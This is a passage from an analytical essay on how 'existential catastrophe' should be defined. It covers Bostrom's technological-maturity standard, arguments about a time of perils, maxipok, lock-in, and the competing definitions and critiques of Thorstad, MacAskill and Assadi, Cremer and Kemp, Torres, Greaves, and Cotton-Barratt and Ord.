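Thorstad compares this to a person who faces a 20% chance of dying every day. It makes sense to spend a lot on surviving if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might as well enjoy the time left.

The simple model omits the growth that makes maturity attractive, so Thorstad also considers futures that grow more valuable over time. If a civilization expanded through space in all directions, for example, the value of each century might grow with the cube of the time elapsed. Removing this century's risk would then be worth about 600 centuries like the present one at a constant risk of 20%, and about 750 million at a constant risk of 0.2%.

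An early leap in population could matter more than steady growth. Thorstad calculates that a solar system filled from the start with 10¹⁹ lives per century would have an expected 4 × 10¹⁹ future lives, even at a constant 20% risk per century. That is huge by present standards but a negligible fraction of the 10⁵² lives in Bostrom's estimate. At that risk, humanity would have about one chance in five billion of lasting a hundred centuries, and using most of the reachable universe would take billions of years. Bostrom's larger estimates therefore depend on a time of perils, however quickly humanity grows at first.

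Bostrom's estimate of future lives on Earth alone requires humanity to survive for ten million centuries. To have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting that long, humanity would have to keep existential risk below about two in a million per century. Bostrom's claim that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives is arithmetically correct if he means the total risk over the whole future. But Thorstad objects that people today mostly influence the risk in their own and nearby centuries, and that a small change in the total may require an enormous change in the risk per century.

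Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting a time of perils. One is that humanity will become wiser, for instance by acting as a single community instead of as separate countries. But India and China each already have more than 15% of the world's people, so unifying the world would make existential risk less than seven times as important to them, which is far too small an increase to support the argument. Another reason is that people will settle other planets. Colonies would help against natural disasters, but Toby Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes over the next century at only one in ten thousand, compared with one in six for all existential risks. Settlements within the solar system would offer much less protection against an engineered disease or a hostile AI.

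A third reason comes from an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. In the model, as people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they spend more on safety and the risk eventually falls towards zero. Thorstad replies that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, when most of the risk seems to come from technology. Safety technologies can be dangerous too, since a system for deflecting asteroids from Earth could also direct them towards it. The model also assumes that society divides its resources optimally, although each country has an incentive to leave the cost of safety to others.

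These objections don't settle the matter, because Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI will end the time of perils, perhaps by putting civilization under the control of a single entity that can manage existential risks. Bostrom is optimistic for a similar reason. If superintelligence came soon and did this, the dangerous period would also be short. But this is a conjecture about what such a system could and would do, and the case for maturity depends heavily on it.

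### Whether surviving futures fall into two groups

William MacAskill and Guive Assadi object in *Beyond Existential Risk* (Forethought, 2026) that under maxipok, every future without an existential catastrophe counts as "OK", however much better some are than others. They argue that even if the danger passes, altruists might do more good by improving the futures in which humanity survives than by making survival more likely.

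They divide the effect of an action into two parts. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and *K* the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it, measured relative to catastrophe. If an action changes these from *P₀* and *K₀* to *P₁* and *K₁*, its total effect is:

(*P₁* − *P₀*)*K₀* + *P₁*(*K₁* − *K₀*)

They call (*P₁* − *P₀*)*K₀* the existential impact, because it comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The rest is the trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better or worse if no catastrophe happens.

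Suppose that small terrorist groups can make weapons capable of killing everyone, and that a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. The government would also lock in more authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, permanently lowering the value of civilization by 5%. If the future is worth 100 when civilization survives without the government, the existential impact is +1 and the trajectory impact is −5. The expected value falls from 99 to 95, a loss of about 4%, yet the government is still the better choice under maxipok. If the government instead removed a 10% risk of extinction, it would be worth having despite the same 5% loss.

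Maxipok would rarely go wrong in this way if surviving futures were nearly all near-best or near-worthless. An action could then do little except move humanity from one group to the other, which is what reducing existential risk does. Bostrom said in an earlier comment, which MacAskill and Assadi quote, that the concept of existential risk is less useful if futures vary continuously in value. But he also suggested that many sufficiently good civilizations would "over time asymptote to the optimal track". On this view, a civilization that started with 1% of the possible value might eventually achieve 90% of it.

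MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator could discover what is morally best and not care, or avoid hearing arguments that might change his mind. Very rich people might have no wealth left for doing good after satisfying their selfish desires, because some of those desires have no natural limit. People with mistaken moral views might fill space with temples to their favorite god. Convergence therefore requires that future people discover what is good, want to bring it about, and remain free to do so.

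Other arguments could support the premise. If value has a fairly low upper limit, many happy futures might be close to it. But MacAskill and Assadi find it much less plausible that there is a limit to how bad a future can be, so terrible futures could still vary greatly in value. Or the best use of resources might be more than a thousand times better than nearly all other likely uses, which would make ordinary good futures almost worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi take no position on this, but note that different groups might divide space between them. If only some groups used their share in the best way, the future could have any value between the two extremes.

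Whether dividing space would make the future easier to improve may depend on how many groups share it. If thousands of independent groups each took a small share, their good and bad choices might average out to about the same total whatever anyone did beforehand, so preventing extinction before the division could still be the best option. The objection is stronger if a few groups take most of space, because a change in one group's values or share would have a large effect.

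Maxipok also has a more modest defense, since Bostrom calls it "at best" a rule of thumb. Such a rule can be useful even if it sometimes gives the wrong answer, as long as it does better than the alternatives. MacAskill and Assadi attack a stronger claim, that in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best at reducing existential risk. The world government is a counterexample to that claim, but it doesn't show how often maxipok gives the wrong answer. Rival countries may also find it easier to agree to avoid extinction than to agree on what kind of civilization should follow.

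Their alternative is to work on every issue where decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%, including the rights of digital beings and the allocation of resources in space. This covers cases that maxipok misses, but it requires people to judge which values and institutions would be better for the very long term. The counterexamples show that reducing existential risk shouldn't be the only priority, but it could still be the main one.

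### Maturity and lock-in

Improvements other than preventing a catastrophe matter for the long-term future only if they last. MacAskill and Assadi think that lock-in, an event after which some feature of civilization is very unlikely to change, is at least as likely this century as extinction. They also point out that if the effects of everything except extinction faded over millions of years, that would be a reason to prevent only extinction, whereas maxipok also calls for preventing other existential catastrophes, such as a permanent dictatorship.

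In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that technological maturity would make lock-in easier. New technologies have often disrupted existing powers, but a society that had discovered essentially everything would face no more such disruptions. Its rulers could also live indefinitely and design successors who shared their values. They could instruct an AI system to enforce a constitution, store copies of the system in many places, and reload the original to check that later versions still had the same goals.

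MacAskill's use of "maturity" is slightly stricter than Bostrom's. Bostrom already counts a civilization as mature if it could quickly invent the missing technologies, but it might still go through upheavals as it invented them. Lock-in could also begin long before maturity. A government that was secure for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and keep extending its rule until it had the technology to stay in power indefinitely.

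The stability that would protect a good mature civilization from ruin could also preserve a mediocre one. For example, if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, the groups that first settle them could keep them indefinitely. No conqueror could take everything, but if half the settlers had poor values, half of space might stay badly used forever. Such a future would be neither near-best nor near-worthless. The best chance to improve it might come before humanity reaches technological maturity, while people can still influence who settles space and under what rules.

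## Objections to defining catastrophe by technological maturity

### A billion years without progress

Suppose people live on Earth for a billion years, sustainably and with fair shares for everyone, but make no major technological progress. They never reach technological maturity, so under Bostrom's classification their future is permanent stagnation and therefore an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp use this case against the definition in *Democratising Risk* (2024), a book chapter that grew out of a 2021 paper. They expect many people to reject a standard that puts such a future in the same category as near-term extinction in a nuclear war. Grba repeats the objection in *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025).

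Bostrom accepts the comparison, describing his other classes of existential risk as "of comparable seriousness" to extinction. By his estimates, the sustainable society would contain 10¹⁶ lives and a mature civilization could contain 10⁵², so the society would realize only 10⁻³⁶ of the possible lives. If a future is worth the sum of the welfare in it, and all these lives are equally good, the society's stagnation is almost as great a loss as extinction. Even if lives on Earth were so happy that each was worth a million of the others, the society would realize only 10⁻³⁰ of the possible value. Excluding digital minds also makes little difference. Bostrom estimates that there could be 10³² lives for biological humans in space, so the fraction would be 10⁻¹⁶, again valuing all lives equally.

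The definition counts the sustainable society as an existential catastrophe, but Bostrom denies that every existential catastrophe must be bad overall. Whether the society is nearly as bad as extinction depends mostly on the theory of value and partly on empirical facts. On a view that ranks futures by average welfare, the sustainable society could be better than a vast civilization of less happy people, and there would be nothing to regret about its stagnation. If space travel and digital minds turned out to be impossible, a mature civilization, like the sustainable society, might support only about 10¹⁶ lives. Failing to mature might then lose little value even on the total view, yet the society would still be permanently stagnant.

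The definition itself affects decisions when people follow maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximizing the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. For example, people might have to choose between a guaranteed billion years in the sustainable society and an attempt at maturity that has a 1% chance of going well and a 99% chance of killing everyone. The sustainable society is not an "OK outcome", so maxipok favors the attempt, which has a 1% chance of producing one. Adding up expected lives also favors the attempt, by 10⁵⁰ to 10¹⁶, but people who reject that method have no reason to follow maxipok here.

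This choice is better as a test of values than as a forecast, because nobody is likely to face it in such a pure form. A society can live sustainably for a very long time and develop its technology later, and Bostrom would regard a delay of several million years as brief. Baum and colleagues also doubt that a civilization like today's could last a billion years, given how often major extinctions have occurred in Earth's history.

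### Whose values the definition contains

Cremer and Kemp trace the definition to what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines three beliefs. Transhumanism is the view that enhanced and posthuman ways of living are worth exploring. Total utilitarianism is the view that people should maximize the sum of well-being. Strong longtermism is the view that, in at least some situations, people ought to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the long-run future.

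Cremer and Kemp argue that few people share this combination of views. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes total utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. This is weak evidence about the sustainable society, since an association's membership doesn't show how many outsiders agree with it. They acknowledge that nobody knows how many people would accept transhumanist premises if asked, and that an unpopular view may be true. But they object to researchers who speak for humanity relying on a single unrepresentative view while the moral questions remain open.

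The charge that Bostrom's definition builds in these values is partly right. Whether a society has failed to reach maturity is the descriptive half of the classification, so people of any moral outlook could agree on it. A society can also acquire the power to enhance its members without using it. But there would be little reason to draw the line at maturity unless a great deal of value lay beyond it, and Bostrom's main argument that it does relies on adding up lives.

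Cremer and Kemp also object that the approach gives lower priority to disasters that leave maturity attainable. Bostrom warns against wasting scarce altruism on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy", and they think these could include work on catastrophes that kill a large part of humanity. They add that nobody can neatly sort disasters in advance into those that leave maturity attainable and those that don't. Economists struggle to forecast national output a year ahead, and it is an open question whether a single catastrophe can change humanity's long-term course. This is a good reason not to dismiss a disaster as recoverable, but it doesn't count against maturity in particular. Someone who cared only about extinction and ranked causes by expected value would also give recoverable disasters lower priority.

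In Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, the philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of longtermism, reads "economic productivity and control over nature" as a program of subjugating nature and maximizing output. Torres considers this a narrowly Western ideal that ignores, among others, Muslim, feminist and disabled people's ideas of the future. On this view, people should worry about human extinction in the ordinary sense but not about existential risk in Bostrom's sense.

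Control is a capability, though, and a mature civilization could use it to leave forests alone. Torres also complains that nobody asks what would be best for other animals, but Bostrom raises this in a note. He writes that if it is important to help wild animals that suffer, a humanity that matured without helping them could count as flawed realization. Torres might well see such help as further domination. People who think that nobody should hold so much power, however they use it, cannot accept maturity as a neutral standard.

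Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, argues that Bostrom's definition can fail to count the extermination of the human species as an existential catastrophe. In Torres's example, someone copies a religious extremist's mind onto a computer. The copy multiplies, and its successors become superintelligent, exterminate the human species, master every technology, settle the cosmos and live happily. Bostrom uses "humanity" broadly to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, so humanity has survived. Torres was writing about the 2002 definition, but the 2013 classes give the same result. The successors are technologically mature, so no existential catastrophe has occurred unless their world realizes only a small part of the possible value. Bostrom could reply that a massacre can be monstrous without being an existential catastrophe, but few people who want to protect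 humanity's future have this outcome in mind. Torres suggests defining the threatened group as the present population or any future one that "we care about", which handles the case but makes the concept depend even more on values.

### Whether success requires using everything

According to Cremer and Kemp, Bostrom's typology counts anything short of "the full exploitation of available matter" as a failure. Their description of maturity is wrong because it includes acquiring resources, whereas Bostrom expects a civilization to mature while it still holds little more than one planet. He also requires only that the relevant technologies be available, so a civilization could be mature even if it left almost all matter untouched.

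The claim is closer to the truth for flawed realization. Bostrom hopes that humanity will eventually gather most of the resources it can reach in space and use them almost as well as possible. If a mature civilization permanently confined itself to Earth, it would realize about the same tiny fraction of possible lives as the sustainable society, and on the total view its future would be dismally flawed. Bostrom can therefore condemn a civilization for leaving matter unused without denying that it is mature.

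"Full" is still an exaggeration. A flawed realization has to lose most of the possible value, so a civilization that used half the reachable galaxies well and left the rest as wilderness would not count as one. A flaw is also not irremediable while people remain free to correct it. The theory of value matters too, because leaving a galaxy alone would lose nothing if an untouched galaxy were worth as much as a populated one.

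### Reasons that do not rely on adding up lives

Bostrom argues that people have reason to prevent existential catastrophe even if they reject utilitarianism. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who bases concern for the future on loyalty to a shared human project. The project includes a more just and peaceful society, the pursuit of knowledge, the arts, and people's hopes for their children and grandchildren. Bostrom adds that an existential catastrophe would frustrate many strong preferences, and that the living may have a duty to pass on what their ancestors left them. Religious believers may think that God would object to the destruction of his creation.

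These are good reasons to avoid extinction, but most give little reason to pursue technological maturity. The sustainable society would continue nearly all of Adams's project for a billion years. Scientific inquiry might suffer if it depended on better instruments, but Adams also values continuity with the past, which a radical transformation could break. The inheritance would pass safely from one generation to the next. The argument from preferences depends on what people want, and many may not want a posthuman future.

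Bostrom also appeals to democracy. He argues that if informed deliberation among everyone affected should settle public policy, then people should work to prevent existential catastrophe, provided a majority would come to support this after reflection. Most people would probably vote against extinction, but Cremer and Kemp dispute whether they would vote against a comfortable, permanent plateau, and Bostrom offers no evidence on this.

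Bostrom defends maturity more directly by appealing to moral uncertainty. People may be badly confused about what is valuable, and may not yet be able to imagine the best futures. They therefore have reason to preserve and improve their ability to recognize value and act on it, which Bostrom thinks requires better judgment and coordination as well as far greater technology and resources. A mature civilization could still adopt a simple life if it decided that was best, but a society that had lost the chance to mature could not later choose maturity.

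This supports keeping maturity within reach more than it supports reaching it. If each generation of the sustainable society could develop new technology but chose not to, it would preserve the option for its successors. Bostrom would still call the result permanent stagnation, since humanity never matured, but for most of the billion years nobody would have destroyed anything. Maturing can also close options, because the attempt might kill everyone and mature technology could make a bad regime permanent. As Cremer and Kemp point out, people also have to make contested choices along the way. A transhumanist may think slower technological progress threatens humanity's potential, while others think faster progress does.

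Bostrom also cannot settle the matter by arguing that we should prevent stagnation because it might be bad. He argues that people who are unsure whether a loss of biodiversity would be bad in itself, but are sure that it would not be good, have a reason to prevent it. This argument does not give people a reason to prevent stagnation if they think the sustainable society might be *better* than a mature civilization.

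*Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, an essay that answers two of Torres's articles, defends longtermism differently, taking "potential" to refer first of all to the people who could exist and have worthwhile lives. It says longtermists need not be total utilitarians, transhumanists or space enthusiasts. Some may think humanity would fulfill its potential by living on Earth for the next billion years in peace, health and greater equality. The aim is to avoid extinction and lock-in so that future people can decide for themselves.

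This is a good defense of longtermism, since even 10¹⁶ future lives would be more than a million times the number of people alive today. But it gives up maturity as the standard, because a future that Bostrom would classify as permanent stagnation could count as a success. The essay rightly points out that Bostrom objects to *permanently* ruling out changes to human nature and doesn't demand that anyone make them. However, his classification also requires humanity to attain the capability at some point, and the essay offers no reason to insist on that.

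### One dictatorship and four definitions

Other definitions of existential catastrophe do not refer to technological maturity. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives a case that they classify differently. A totalitarian regime takes over the world and will very probably last until humanity dies out, but people have about a 1% chance of overthrowing it.

Bostrom's classification of the takeover depends on what happens later. If the regime lasts, the result is permanent stagnation, or flawed realization if the regime's technology is mature. If people overthrow it and go on to flourish, there was no existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, discuss a nearly identical case and find either answer strange. If the takeover is not an existential catastrophe, people should still try to prevent it for the same reasons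 they should try to prevent one. If it is one and humanity escapes, the supposedly permanent loss was temporary. The problem is mostly about labeling, since a takeover with a 99% chance of leading to existential catastrophe would deserve almost as much effort to prevent as one that was certain to.

Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, without reference to technological maturity. *The Precipice* (Ord 2020) explains this as "getting locked into a bad set of futures", such as extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization, or an inescapable dystopia. Whether the dictatorship counts as an existential catastrophe under this definition depends on whether a 1% chance of escape is enough to preserve humanity's potential.

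Cotton-Barratt and Ord instead define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Suppose a free future is worth 100, the dictatorship is worth nothing, and humanity was previously certain to be free. The takeover lowers the expected value from 100 to 1, so it is an existential catastrophe whether or not anyone escapes. If the regime later eliminates the chance of escape, the value falls from 1 to 0, which is a second existential catastrophe. If people overthrow the regime, the value returns to 100, a gain that Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an existential *eucatastrophe*.

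Cotton-Barratt and Ord illustrate the problem with counting only extinction as an existential catastrophe by imagining a regime that takes over and rules for thousands of years until a supervolcano kills everyone. Only the eruption would count, although humanity had already lost most of its future when the regime took over. They still recommend the term "extinction risk" wherever it fits, because everybody understands it.

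| Existential catastrophe is | Dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape | Sustainable society for a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to reach maturity, or reaching it and failing | Only if nobody escapes | Yes |
| Loss of long-term potential | Depends on the meaning of "potential" | Depends on the meaning of "potential" |
| Loss of a large fraction of expected value | Yes, at the takeover | Yes on the total view; perhaps not on others |
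| Premature extinction only | No | No, unless dying with the Earth is premature |

### Why potential reduces to expected value

Greaves argues that "potential" is best understood as expected value by eliminating two alternatives. One is that potential means the value of the best future still possible. Strictly speaking, hardly anything ever becomes impossible, so on this definition even extinction might not destroy humanity's potential, since a random quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble humanity atom by atom. A dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape would also leave humanity's potential intact, because the best future would still be possible.

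Potential might instead mean how well things would go if humanity took the best available course of action. Greaves rejects this definition, since many existential catastrophes are terrible because people will not act well. If everyone under a dictatorship, including the dictators, did what was best, the regime would soon end. To explain why the dictatorship is a catastrophe, one has to consider how likely each future is. Weighting the value of each future by its probability gives the expected value.

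Greaves does not claim that the argument is conclusive, and someone could object that wasting an opportunity is different from losing it. A free civilization that will almost certainly squander its future has a low expected value, but it still has great potential in an ordinary sense. The argument is more convincing for the dictatorship, where most people have no real power to choose.

A definition based on expected value also has complications. Anyone using it has to decide how large a fraction counts as "large"; Greaves suggests that 90% or 50% would be reasonable. They also have to specify whose probabilities to use. Suppose the regime is impossible to overthrow, but people find this out only later. Their estimate of the future's value collapses when they learn the truth, even though the catastrophe was the takeover rather than the discovery. Greaves prefers to solve this by asking what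 an event would bring about rather than what it would be evidence for. The definition also includes a case in which a sadist creates and tortures an astronomical number of people this century, after which life returns to normal. Bostrom's definition would exclude this case because the loss, though it could be as large as that from extinction, is not permanent.

On the total view, the sustainable society still counts as a catastrophe under the changed definition. If humanity had a 1% chance of a future with 10⁵² lives, the expected number was at least 10⁵⁰. An event that confined people to Earth with their present technology would leave 10¹⁶ lives, only 10⁻³⁴ of that number. Those lives would be half of what humanity could expect only if the chance of the larger future were no more than about 2 × 10⁻³⁶. One participant in an online discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* accepts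 this consequence and wants to count futures that stop progress as catastrophes even if billions of people have good lives. Another complains that the definition now depends entirely on the word "value", which people interpret in very different ways.

Greaves also describes replacing the evaluative words in a definition with a description that one believes picks out the important cases. This makes the definition easier to apply, but people with different moral or factual beliefs may find that it picks out the wrong cases. "Never reaches technological maturity" is such a description. It is a good substitute for "loses most of the possible value" if Bostrom is right about what a mature civilization could achieve and about the value of adding more lives, but a bad one for people who think the sustainable society is good enough.

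### Stating the standard openly

Cremer and Kemp credit Bostrom's explicit commitments with "the advantage of transparency", because critics can see what he values and reject it. They think Ord's more abstract wording hides similar values. Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe from existential risk and only then deliberate at length about what its potential is, a stage he calls the Long Reflection. Cremer and Kemp object that people cannot tell whether their potential is safe until they have some idea of what it is. They concede that nearly everyone would reject certain futures, such as extinction, so work on preventing those could begin at once. The objection applies mainly to cases such as the sustainable society, where people disagree about whether anything has gone wrong.

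They propose separating the questions that the term "existential risk" combines. Scientists could study the causes of global catastrophes and extinction, and philosophers could examine whether extinction would be bad and which kinds of society are worth having. Researchers could then estimate how likely technology is to stagnate without having to decide whether stagnation would be bad.

Baum and colleagues, including Torres, come close to this in their 2019 classification of humanity's long-term trajectories. In a status quo trajectory, civilization stays broadly as it is. In a catastrophe trajectory, one or more events significantly harm it. In a technological transformation trajectory, radical breakthroughs put it on a fundamentally different course, and in an astronomical trajectory, it spreads beyond Earth. A future can belong to more than one class, for example if a new technology leads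 to a catastrophe.

The sustainable society would be on a status quo trajectory, which doesn't imply that it had failed. Baum and colleagues leave the evaluation to ethical theories, which may value total welfare, average welfare, the condition of the worst off, or humanity's survival and flourishing whatever its numbers. Some theories give so much weight to suffering that they could count population growth as bad. The scheme still involves value judgments, since "harm" is an evaluative word and the choice of what to measure depends partly on ethics. For that reason, Baum and colleagues leave the vertical axis of their graphs unlabeled. Their classes also don't show which future to aim for, so anyone who wants to set priorities still needs a theory of value.
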